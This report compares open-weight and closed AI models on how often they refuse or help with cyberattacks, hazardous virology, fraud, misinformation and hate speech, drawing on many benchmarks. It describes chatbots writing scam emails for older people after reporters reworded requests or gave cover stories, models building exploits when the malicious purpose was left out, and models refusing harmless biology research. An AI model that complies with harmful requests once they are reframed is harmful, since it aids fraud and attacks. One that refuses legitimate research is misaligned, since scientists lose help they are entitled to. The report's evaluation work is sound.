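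That fits GLM 5.1's high AIR-Bench score and counts against the idea that open-weight models generally help anyone who asks for a cyberattack. But the test is small, and its main score counts only replies that complied fully, so it might miss replies that gave some useful help.

### Hacking tasks with no stated purpose

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. This work is not necessarily malicious, since researchers also do it to show how serious a flaw is. CAISI counted how many messages a model completed, up to a maximum of 300, before it or its safeguards stopped the work, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

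The contrast with the 30 malicious requests suggests that GLM-5.2's refusals depend largely on how the user describes the request. A criminal who leaves out the motive would get much more help than one who mentions it. Any safeguard that relies on the model's own judgement has this weakness, and a closed model could have it too.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either research or harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber benchmark on it.

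The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also saw few refusals from open-weight models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, on subjects such as finding flaws in websites and breaking codes, and on longer simulated attacks on computer networks. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code), but not consistently enough to prevent the testing. UK AISI doesn't report how often closed models refused the same tasks, so its result is evidence that these open-weight models help, but not that they help more than closed models do.

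Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI, behaved the same way. CAISI reports that in tests by the American and British institutes, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

These results point in one direction, but they come from only three developers, all of them Chinese. They don't show how Mistral's models, or open-weight models from American companies, would respond to the same tasks. The evidence on closed models is even thinner, with only one clear case, Claude Opus 4.7. CAISI also ran the closed models with their service filters on but the open-weight models without any, as they would be on a user's own machine.

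Differences between developers can be even larger in tests with adversarial attacks. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, found that DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests in such tests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

### How useful the help is

A model's willingness to help with cyberattacks matters more if it is good at them. CAISI tested models on the full ExploitBench, which measures the percentage of possible attack steps a model achieves. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. CAISI turned off the closed models' service filters for this comparison to measure their full capability.

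GLM-5.2 therefore performs well below the strongest closed models, but about as well as closed models released only months earlier. UK AISI found that it performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. One of these networks takes 32 steps to attack, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long run on that network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker but cost $1.19.

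So a malicious user may have to choose between a more capable closed model that might refuse and an open-weight model that probably won't but lags slightly behind in capability. For many crimes, the open-weight model may be capable enough.

The same compliance also helps defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents. A closed model that refuses nearly every offensive task would presumably also refuse some requests from security teams. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

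Whether a freely available hacking model helps defenders more than criminals depends mainly on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find. If most organisations could repair their systems within days, the model might help them more. Many can't, so a refusal that delays an attacker by a few months would be worth some inconvenience to security researchers.

Z.ai has since become more cautious. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls, though users can remove any that it builds into the weights.

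### Hazardous virology questions

The clearest difference on weapons comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

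Experts then picked the questions that a model should refuse because the answers could be misused. The Center for AI Safety runs models on this subset, and the Future of Life Institute collected the scores on May 15, 2026.

| Model | Release | Questions answered | Questions refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 42.3% | 57.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 43.9% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 84.0% | 16.0% |
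| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | Closed | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | Open-weight | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open-weight | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Closed average | | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| Open-weight average | | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The figures in the "answered" column are the published ones, and they are easy to misread. The Future of Life Institute says the test measures the rate of refusal, which would make 100 a perfect score, but it also marks lower scores as better. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* confirms that lower is safer, describing the test as a measure of how useful a model is at answering dual-use biology questions.

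The figures can't be the share of correct answers either, because Mistral Large 3 is very unlikely to have got every question right on a test where specialists average 22%. A score of 100 most likely means that the model attempted every question, regardless of how good its answers were.

On this reading, the category gap is about 26 percentage points. It depends on Claude and Grok. Without them, the gap shrinks to 5 points, because the other closed models refused an average of 5.7%. Unlike the AIR-Bench gap, it doesn't depend on Mistral Large 3, because all three open-weight models answered nearly everything.

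The models in the table with substantial refusal rates were all closed, but being closed clearly isn't enough to make a model refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-max-preview, both closed, each answered about 199 of every 200 questions, more than the open-weight GLM 5.1 did. Someone with access to all eight models could get an attempted answer from any of the three open-weight models and from at least two of the closed ones.

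The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. These safeguards would explain high refusal rates at a few companies better than a general difference between open and closed models would.

### The open-weight model that refuses harmless biology

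RefusalBench, which tests models on biology prompts, appears to contradict the virology results. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, refused 91% of the harmless prompts, while Grok 4.20, a closed model, refused 3%.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compares how models treat legitimate research requests. It uses 141 prompts about designing proteins, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set ask for the same task but name different biological targets. The first target is an ordinary human protein. The second comes from an organism that requires a high-security laboratory or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority. The third is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. If a model refuses only the third prompt, the task itself can't be the reason.

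The researchers sent each prompt to each model five times, with an instruction to act as a helpful computational biology assistant and answer as fully as possible. Three judge models, none from a company whose models were being tested, labelled the replies. A different pair of judges labelled the replies from NVIDIA's Nemotron, which was added to the study later. A separate set of 15 prompts contains requests that any model should refuse.

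The table below covers one main model from each of twelve companies, using the *RefusalBench* leaderboard from Weidener's company, Applied Scientific Intelligence. The leaderboard reports Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on clearly dangerous prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. The last column adds the harmless rate back to show the refusal rate on clearly dangerous prompts.

| Model | Release | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Clearly dangerous prompts refused |
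|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 3% | 82% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 4% | 17% | 96% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Closed | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Open-weight | 0% | 7% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | 0% | 9% | 73% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | Open-weight | 3% | 9% | 48% |
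| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open-weight | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Closed average | | 28.4% | 57.6% | 81.0% |
| Open-weight average | | 13.4% | 17.4% | 44.7% |
| **Gap** | | **15.0** | **40.2** | **36.3** |

Kimi K2.6 is the exception among the open-weight models. The other six each refused at most 3% of the harmless prompts and at most 9% of the dual-use ones. Kimi has no score in the virology table, so its refusals here don't contradict those results. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have open-weight models in both tests, and those models rarely refused in the virology test or on the dual-use prompts here.

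The closed models also rank similarly on both tests, with Claude and Grok refusing often and Gemini rarely. GPT-5.5 is the main exception. It refused 88% of the dual-use prompts but only 16% of the virology questions.

The difference in difficulty may explain this. A dual-use prompt in RefusalBench names its toxin or organism, and one example in Weidener and colleagues' paper also labels the target as a controlled agent. A model can refuse such a prompt based on those words alone. The virology questions are about why an experiment isn't working, and it may take a specialist to see which answers would be dangerous. A model could therefore refuse any prompt that contains an alarming name and still answer the more hazardous question.

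LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* also supports this explanation. It compared refusals of routine laboratory tasks with refusals of tasks designed to be risky but worded to avoid obvious warning signs. Models that refused more of one also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. LatchBio concludes that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal.

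### What counts as a good refusal rate in biology

The overall refusal rate is a poor measure here, as a comparison of Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 shows. Kimi refused 95% of RefusalBench prompts, more than any other model on the leaderboard, but its refusal rate was only 4 points higher on dual-use prompts than on harmless ones. Grok refused 46% overall, and its rate was 79 points higher on dual-use prompts than on harmless ones. Both refused every clearly dangerous prompt. Grok would therefore be far more useful to a biologist, with no loss of safety that this test can detect.

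Claude's refusals have become less selective. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused all the dual-use prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 33% to 77%. Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the harmless prompts, though this figure isn't strictly comparable because some of the judges were different. Weidener and colleagues think Anthropic's refusals depend more on how users reach the model, possibly through a service filter, than on the model's weights.

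The dual-use column also needs careful reading, because refusing isn't always right. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could become part of a treatment or a detection kit. Weidener and colleagues leave open whether strict filters prevent meaningful harm or mostly obstruct research. They also found that nine of 18 leading models often answered dual-use prompts with warnings but still gave part of what the user wanted, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

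The 15 clearly dangerous prompts are therefore the best guide to safety in RefusalBench. The open-weight models refused these 36 percentage points less often than the closed ones, and the gap is still 29 points without Mistral Large 3. DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral refused almost none. But two open-weight models, Nemotron 3 Super and GLM-5, refused most of the prompts, while two closed models, Amazon's Nova Pro and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, refused only 9% and about 10%.

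These refusal rates can change a lot depending on the instructions that come before the prompt. Weidener and colleagues tried four other versions of those instructions on 36 of the prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 7 points, while those of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Nova Pro changed by 27 to 87 points. The ranking of the companies stayed the same. A business that builds on an open-weight model may therefore find it much more or much less cautious than the leaderboard suggests, depending on how the business sets it up.

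### Other evidence on biology and chemistry

Companies ranked in a similar order on CAISI's biology test. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded compliance and detail, not accuracy, so some of the detailed answers may have been wrong.

This result makes Kimi K2.6's refusals in RefusalBench harder to explain. CAISI lists Kimi among the models in its safety and security tests, which it ran without added filters. If the biology comparison included Kimi, Kimi was more willing than GLM-5.2 to answer sensitive questions. Yet in RefusalBench, which tested models through online services, Kimi refused nearly everything and GLM-5 refused very little. The two tests asked different questions, which may explain the reversal, or a filter on the service may have produced some of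 Kimi's refusals. Running the RefusalBench prompts on Kimi's downloaded weights would help distinguish these explanations.

Some closed models also refuse large parts of ordinary biology tests. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 declined between 35% and 90% of the questions in its tests of pathology and molecular biology. These tests measure ability, so the refusals are weak evidence of how well the models separate dangerous questions from safe ones. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that SecureBio built for that purpose, with 542 prompts that cover both kinds.

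*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a wider survey, suggests that weak refusals of harmful biology prompts are common. On one set of prompts, SciKnowEval, 40% of leading models refused more than four fifths, and 35% refused fewer than half. On another, SOSBench-Bio, only 15% of models refused more than four fifths, and 35% refused less than one fifth. These figures don't separate open-weight from closed models, but refusal rates vary enough that the two groups could differ.

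These comparisons cover chemical weapons much less, and the closest result is about drugs. Weidener and colleagues cite an experiment by Noever and McKee in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances, while a Mistral model attempted all of them. The experiment tested four models, so its results are better evidence about those companies than about open weights.

In AIR-Bench's 2024 results, models refused fewer requests about nuclear facilities than about electrical grids or air traffic control. Zeng and colleagues placed the nuclear requests under the unsafe autonomous operation of systems, so they concern letting an AI system run a nuclear plant, not building a bomb.

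## Do open-weight models help more with fraud and misinformation?

Some open-weight models help with fraud far more than closed models do, but the clearest cases are Mistral's. Other open-weight models overlap with closed models in how much they help. When reporters asked six chatbots for scam material in 2025, two of the four that helped most came from developers of closed models and two from developers of open-weight models.

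The evidence on misinformation is weaker, because the best-known audits mostly record chatbots getting the news wrong rather than writing falsehoods on request. The clearest recent result on writing falsehoods comes from a Mistral chatbot, which complied with most such requests, but the auditors didn't test any closed chatbot with the same requests.

### Why these requests are hard to refuse

Phishing emails, scam letters and false news stories can look ordinary. An appeal for donations is fraudulent only if the charity is fake, and a news story is disinformation only if it is false and someone passes it off as true. Political advertisements are legal in most places. A model that refused to write anything a scammer might use would be useless to fundraisers and to companies that teach their staff to spot scams.

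When Reuters (2025) tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, the chatbot first refused to write emails that would trick older people into donating to a fake charity, and called the idea a scam. Asked again, it wrote three "ethical" fundraising emails for a fictional charity, with places to insert links and much the same text a real charity could have sent.

Developers also have a commercial reason not to be too strict. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that companies balance enforcing rules too strictly against enforcing them too loosely to keep their products competitive. Developers of open-weight models presumably face the same pressure, since they compete for downloads.

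Models answer borderline requests inconsistently. Grok refused to write an email designed to take older people's life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later when a reporter entered the same request in a new session. This inconsistency makes small benchmarks less reliable. SORRY-Bench has ten fraud requests and mostly used a setting that lets a model's replies vary between runs. If two models each comply with fraud requests half the time, their scores on ten requests would differ by about 18 percentage points on average by chance. Only a large difference in a single SORRY-Bench category is therefore good evidence that two models behave differently.

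### Fraud in the benchmarks

In SORRY-Bench's 2024 results on fraud, Claude 2 refused almost everything, while Mistral's models often helped. Between those extremes, open-weight and closed models were mixed. The table gives some of the models' compliance rates over all 44 SORRY-Bench categories, so it is only a rough guide to fraud.

| Models | Release | Overall compliance rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude 2.0, 2.1 and Instant 1.2 | Closed | 5–8% |
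| Llama 2 Chat, three sizes | Open-weight | 12–15% |
| GPT-4, three versions | Closed | 25–29% |
| Gemini Pro | Closed | 33% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Open-weight | 36% |
| Yi 34B | Open-weight | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Open-weight | 56% |
| Mistral 7B, two versions | Open-weight | 67–90% |

Llama 2 complied about half as often as GPT-4. In the full list of 24 models, five had compliance rates above 50%, and all five were Mistral models or models that other teams had built from them. The finding about fraud is therefore mainly about Mistral models and their derivatives.

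Closed models were not uniformly strict either. In AIR-Bench's fraud category, OpenAI's closed models from 2024 refused less often than the most cautious models.

For newer models, the closest published figure on fraud is AIR-Bench's score for Societal Risks, which covers fraud along with political uses, manipulation and defamation. Open-weight and closed models had overlapping scores in both editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. Mistral Large 3 scored so low that it probably helps with a good deal of fraud, though this can't be proved from a score that combines fraud with other harms.

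HELM has released its grades for every prompt in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, for all 66 models on the leaderboard. Comparing the average grades of open-weight and closed models on the fraud prompts would give a far better estimate of the gap in that category than any figure above.

### Scam emails aimed at older people

Reuters tested six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's main models have public weights, as did the Llama models behind Meta AI at the time. The other four ran on closed models.

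When reporters made it clear they wanted to defraud older people, five of the six chatbots mostly refused. Grok, a closed model, wrote a charity scam and suggested ways to make it more urgent. All of them eventually wrote deceptive emails when the reporters pressed them or supplied an innocent-sounding reason.

The chatbots differed on some requests. ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek wrote fake tax demands and fake bank alerts, and gave detailed advice on running a scam from start to finish. Claude and Gemini refused some requests that ChatGPT and Meta AI answered differently in different sessions. But Gemini wrote a scam email for one reporter on the same day it refused a similar request from another.

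Of the four more compliant chatbots, two were closed and two were open-weight, while the two strictest were both closed. This is very weak evidence of a gap, because the two strictest of the six would both be closed 40% of the time even if release status had no effect. The reporters also improvised their requests instead of giving every chatbot the same set.

Reuters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing, sent nine of the chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link. Five of the emails drew clicks: two by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. Reuters warns against ranking the chatbots by these results, because the study wasn't designed to compare them. The reporters had picked the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, as a criminal might.

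All of this concerns chatbots that companies run as services, typically with added filters. DeepSeek's downloaded weights come without those filters, so they may comply more than the chatbot Reuters tested.

For fraud, the larger difference between open-weight and closed models may be that a company running a closed model can look for patterns across thousands of messages and close a scammer's account. OpenAI says its investigators do this, and Anthropic told Reuters that it had banned scammers who were using Claude. Nobody can do this for a model running on the scammer's own computer. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT there for translation, role-play and answering victims' questions. Few of those messages would look criminal on their own, so even a model that refused every obvious scam would have helped.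 Refusal rates don't capture the advantage of monitoring, which probably matters more for fraud than for harms that are obvious from a single request.

Some newer tests place fraud requests in realistic settings. *Responsible AI Bench*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, tests models acting as careers advisers with requests for fake job offers and recruitment scams. It counts a reply as a refusal if the model declines or steers the user towards something safe. This rule is sensible for fraud because the model can often offer an honest version of the text instead.

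### Writing a falsehood and repeating one

A chatbot can spread misinformation by writing a false story that a user asked for, or by giving a false answer to an honest question because its training data or search results were wrong. Only the first is compliance with a harmful request. Training a model to refuse such requests would do little to prevent factual errors like the second.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, measures both in its audits of chatbots. Its analysts write three types of prompt for each false claim. An innocent question asks about the claim neutrally, a leading question assumes it is true, and a "malign" request asks for the claim in a form ready to spread, such as a news story. Some malign requests include instructions meant to bypass safeguards, which makes them harder for a chatbot to refuse than a plain request.

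*Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reports the results separately for each type. In April 2026, NewsGuard tested Le Chat on ten false claims about the war in Iran.

| Type of prompt | What a false answer indicates | English | French |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Innocent | Factual error | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading | Mostly factual error | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
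| Malign | Compliance | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All prompts | A mixture | 15 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The headline figure of 50% in English includes both a compliance rate of 80% and an error rate of only 10% on neutral questions. Ten requests is a small sample, but compliance with eight or nine out of ten in both languages is hard to attribute to chance. It is also consistent with Mistral Large 3's low AIR-Bench scores. However, Mistral has kept some of its models closed, so the model behind Le Chat may not be available to download.

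The Le Chat audit included no closed chatbot, but an earlier NewsGuard audit allows a rough comparison. In that audit, from August 2025, Claude gave false answers to 10% of all prompts and Gemini to 17% (Euronews, 2025). If NewsGuard used the three types of prompt in equal numbers, as it did with Le Chat, Claude complied with at most 30% of the malign requests and Gemini with at most about 50%. These limits assume that all of their false answers were to malign requests. Both are well below Le Chat's 80%, although the audits tested different claims and were eight months apart.

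ChatGPT's results weaken any general conclusion about closed models. In August 2025, it gave false answers 40% of the time, the same as Meta's chatbot and slightly more than Le Chat (about 35%). That overall rate is too high to rule out any compliance rate from 0% to 100%.

### When a refusal counts as a failure

NewsGuard's "fail rate" often counts non-answers as well as repeated false claims, so one model can have a higher fail rate than another while complying less. *DeepSeek Debuts with 83 Percent ‘Fail Rate’* (Wang, Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) found that DeepSeek's new chatbot repeated false claims in 30% of its replies and gave non-answers in another 53%. Ten Western chatbots had an average fail rate of 62% on the same prompts a month earlier. Because non-answers make up well over half of DeepSeek's 83%, that figure overstates how often the chatbot would help a propagandist.

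Tech.co's *DeepSeek Responses Inaccurate 83% of the Time, Experts Find* reports that DeepSeek, like other leading chatbots, tended to answer malign requests with false information. This is one of the few comparisons of compliance between DeepSeek and closed chatbots, and it suggests that their compliance overlaps.

The same problem affects a newer and larger comparison. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) adds that the Chinese chatbots declined to respond 24% of the time and the Western ones 0.5%. Subtracting those non-responses from the failure rates leaves about 29% for the Chinese chatbots and 23.5% for the Western ones, which reduces the gap from 29 points to about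 5 or 6.

"Chinese" and "Western" are also poor substitutes for "open-weight" and "closed". Mistral's chatbot is Western, and Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed.

### Factual errors depend heavily on sources

DeepSeek and Mistral still do rather badly when malign requests are excluded. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims in July 2026, and *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) scored only the answers to innocent and leading questions. The table shows how often some of the chatbots gave false information. Lin and Blachez give Mistral's average and say its Mandarin rate was twice its English rate, so the separate figures for each language are calculated from those.

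| Chatbot | English | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Mistral | 25% | 50% | 38% |
| Meta AI | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| All 11 chatbots | 24% | 33% | 29% |

DeepSeek had the highest average error rate, with Mistral and You.com's assistant just behind, and ChatGPT had the lowest at 13%. DeepSeek and Mistral stand out only in Mandarin. In English, each chatbot answered only 20 questions, and DeepSeek got six wrong, Mistral five, and the average chatbot nearly five.

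A difference in weights can't explain why the same chatbot does twice as badly in another language. Lin and Blachez attribute most of the gap to the chatbots' sources, since Chinese state media dominate the Mandarin-language web. Web search may also have increased false answers in general. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that as chatbots gained access to live search, non-answers fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%.

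A test without DeepSeek or Mistral found similar weaknesses. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard asked six popular American chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of them. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

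These audits therefore test a chatbot together with its search engine. Someone who downloads a model and runs it offline gets neither the search results nor the errors they cause. France's armed forces ministry made this point to NewsGuard about its own customised version of Le Chat, which can't reach the internet. An offline model might know less about this month's news but still write a fake report about it on request.

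### Disinformation and political persuasion on request

HarmBench's misinformation category directly tests compliance with requests for false content. One request includes a profile of an invented voter and asks for a personal email that would persuade her of a false claim about an election. Mazeika and colleagues included requests this detailed because a search engine couldn't easily fulfil them. The published totals for recent models don't separate this category from the others, so they are weak evidence about disinformation.

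Political persuasion is more contentious because much of it is legitimate. In SORRY-Bench, this category covers requests for campaign materials, which many people would want a model to write. A low refusal rate there may show only that the developer allows ordinary political work.

*DeflectBench* (2026) tests a narrower and more dubious kind of persuasion, arguments that rest on a deliberate fallacy. It gave four models the same requests under several stated purposes. When the user claimed to be running a political campaign and named the fallacy, GPT refused every time, another model refused 85% of the time, and the other two almost never refused. The subject of the argument made very little difference.

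The user's stated purpose mattered a great deal, as it did for hacking. When the user asked as a coach, all four models nearly always complied, but at least 89% of each model's compliant replies labelled the fallacy as a fallacy. A labelled fallacy is useful for teaching but much less useful for a campaign, so counting only refusals would miss most of what changed. *DeflectBench* can't show whether open weights matter for political persuasion, because it tested only four models, two at each extreme, and swapping one model for another could create or erase a gap of 40 points or more.

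## Do open-weight models produce more hateful and sexual content?

Hateful text is usually easier to recognise than a scam letter, and most models, open-weight or closed, refuse to write most of it. The main study comparing the two groups on hate is *The Safety Divide*, from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism. It found weak safeguards in many open-weight models, but it included only two closed models, and the best open-weight models scored higher than one of them.

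Whether open-weight models produce more sexual content depends on the material. Nearly all developers forbid sexual material about children and help committing sexual assault, and most models refuse both. Developers disagree about erotica and sex advice, and closed models differ so much on these that whether a model is open-weight or closed is a poor predictor of what it will write.

Some closed models, notably Grok, also refuse less than some open-weight ones.

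### Hate speech by target group

In AIR-Bench's 2024 results, hate speech was the category that the models refused most consistently.

AIR-Bench tests hate speech separately for each protected characteristic, such as age or gender. All the models mostly refused to write hateful text about people's age, but many refused much less often when the text was about people's gender, occupation or genetic information.

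Some of that compliance may be harmless. A cruel joke about lawyers could count as hate speech based on occupation, and many people would be happy for a model to write one. Hatred based on genetic information is so unusual that a model may not recognise it. Compliance with requests for hate speech based on gender is more worrying, because misogynistic abuse is common and a model should be able to recognise it.

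The models mostly give similar results for age, so any gap between open-weight and closed models is more likely to appear for gender or occupation. A single hate speech score could hide that gap.

DBRX Instruct, an open-weight model from the American company Databricks, was far more compliant than the other models tested on AIR-Bench. It refused only 15% of prompts on average, and often helped even in categories that other models widely refused. The strictest models, the closed Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, refused 89%.

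Xie and colleagues similarly found that most models complied with few or none of the requests in SORRY-Bench's hate speech and crime domains. Mistral's models were again the main exception. The first version of Mistral 7B refused only 43 requests in the whole benchmark, so it helped with at least 197 of the 240 in those two domains (82%). Llama 2, which is also open-weight, behaved much more like Claude 2, which refused nearly all of them.

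### The Anti-Defamation League's ten prompts

ADL researchers tested 17 open-weight models in September 2025, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025). The models, which ADL calls open-source, came from developers including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI.

The researchers wrote ten prompts from the point of view of someone with bad intentions but little technical skill. Some concerned antisemitic stereotypes or asked for a persuasive case that the Holocaust didn't happen. Others asked how to make explosives, how to get untraceable guns and silencers, or where to find a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops. A few included a cover story, such as research for a report.

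Each model received each prompt ten times, which produced 170 replies per prompt and 1,700 in all. Harmful content was most common in replies to the prompts about weapons and addresses. It appeared in 68% of replies about guns and silencers and 44% of replies about synagogues and gun shops, although most of the addresses were wrong. The rate for Holocaust denial was 14%.

That 14% is about 24 replies out of 170. Each model had ten attempts, so three very compliant models could have written all 24 while the other 14 wrote none. The average therefore doesn't show that open-weight models in general will write Holocaust denial. ADL argues that any Holocaust denial is too much, which is still a reasonable standard for a developer to meet.

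ADL also reports that no open-weight model refused a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory. This is limited evidence of harm, because a model can respond well by explaining that the theory is false and where it came from. ADL itself says that a safe model should engage with users and redirect them as well as refuse.

The study's most alarming figures concern guns and addresses. They fit ADL's worry about violent attacks on Jews, but they provide little evidence of how readily the models write hate speech.

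### How ADL scored the replies

ADL measured how often a model refused, how often it used evasive wording such as "for educational purposes only" while still giving harmful information, and how often its reply contained harmful content. The researchers searched the replies for typical phrases and keywords, and people reviewed some of the results. ADL then combined the three rates into a "guardrail score":

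score = *a* × refusal rate + *b* × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (1 − harmful content rate)

The weights *a* and *b* vary by prompt. ADL gave refusals the most weight on prompts it thought a model should always decline. A perfect score is 1, which ADL usually writes as 100.

GPT-4o's results show roughly how much refusals count. It refused 82% of the time, wrote no harmful content and was evasive in 1% of its replies, so it lost nearly all its points for not refusing. It scored 94, so not refusing 18% of the time lowered its score by about 6 points. This implies that refusals have a weight of about one third on the prompts it answered. On those prompts, a model that always replied with a careful debunking would score only about 67.

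A model can also get a nearly perfect score by refusing almost everything, as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b did with a 99. ADL acknowledges that constant refusals inflate the score and left the model out of most of its results. Excluding it is defensible, but this removed the highest-scoring open-weight model from those results.

Keyword searches add another source of error. ADL's list of harmful words includes "racist" and "weapon", so a reply that condemns a claim as racist could count as harmful unless a reviewer catches the mistake. When Xie and colleagues tested keyword matching as a judge for SORRY-Bench, its agreement with human labels was 0.37 (kappa), compared with 0.81 for the judge they trained.

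How safe Google's Gemma models appear may depend on the test. Gemma 3 had ADL's lowest score, 57, and the Gemma family's evasion rate of 24% was more than twice that of any other family. Yet in the 2024 AILuminate results, MLCommons gave Gemma 2 9B the same "Very Good" grade as two Claude models. Google may have made Gemma less cautious between versions, or Gemma may handle plain requests well but do badly on ADL's cover stories.

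### GPT-4o and GPT-5 give opposite answers

ADL tested two closed models for comparison, both from OpenAI. The table shows them with the highest- and lowest-scoring open-weight models.

| Model | Release | Guardrail score |
|---|---|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b | Open-weight | 99 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 94 |
| Phi-4 | Open-weight | 84 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 75 |
| Gemma 3 | Open-weight | 57 |

In ADL's tests, GPT-4o scored ten points better than Microsoft's Phi-4, but GPT-5 scored nine points worse than Phi-4. The comparison therefore depends on which closed models are included, since closed models would look clearly safer with GPT-4o alone and less safe than the best open-weight models with GPT-5 alone.

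GPT-5 refused 69% of the time, slightly more often than Phi-4 at 63%, but ADL found harmful content in 26% of GPT-5's replies and in none of GPT-4o's. Among the open-weight models, Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of harmful content, at 5%.

ADL suggests that GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o partly because OpenAI designed it to give "safe completions", meaning partial or general answers to requests that an older model would have refused outright. Such a reply can discuss a stereotype critically and still lose points for not refusing, so ADL warns that the lower score may not mean GPT-5's replies were worse.

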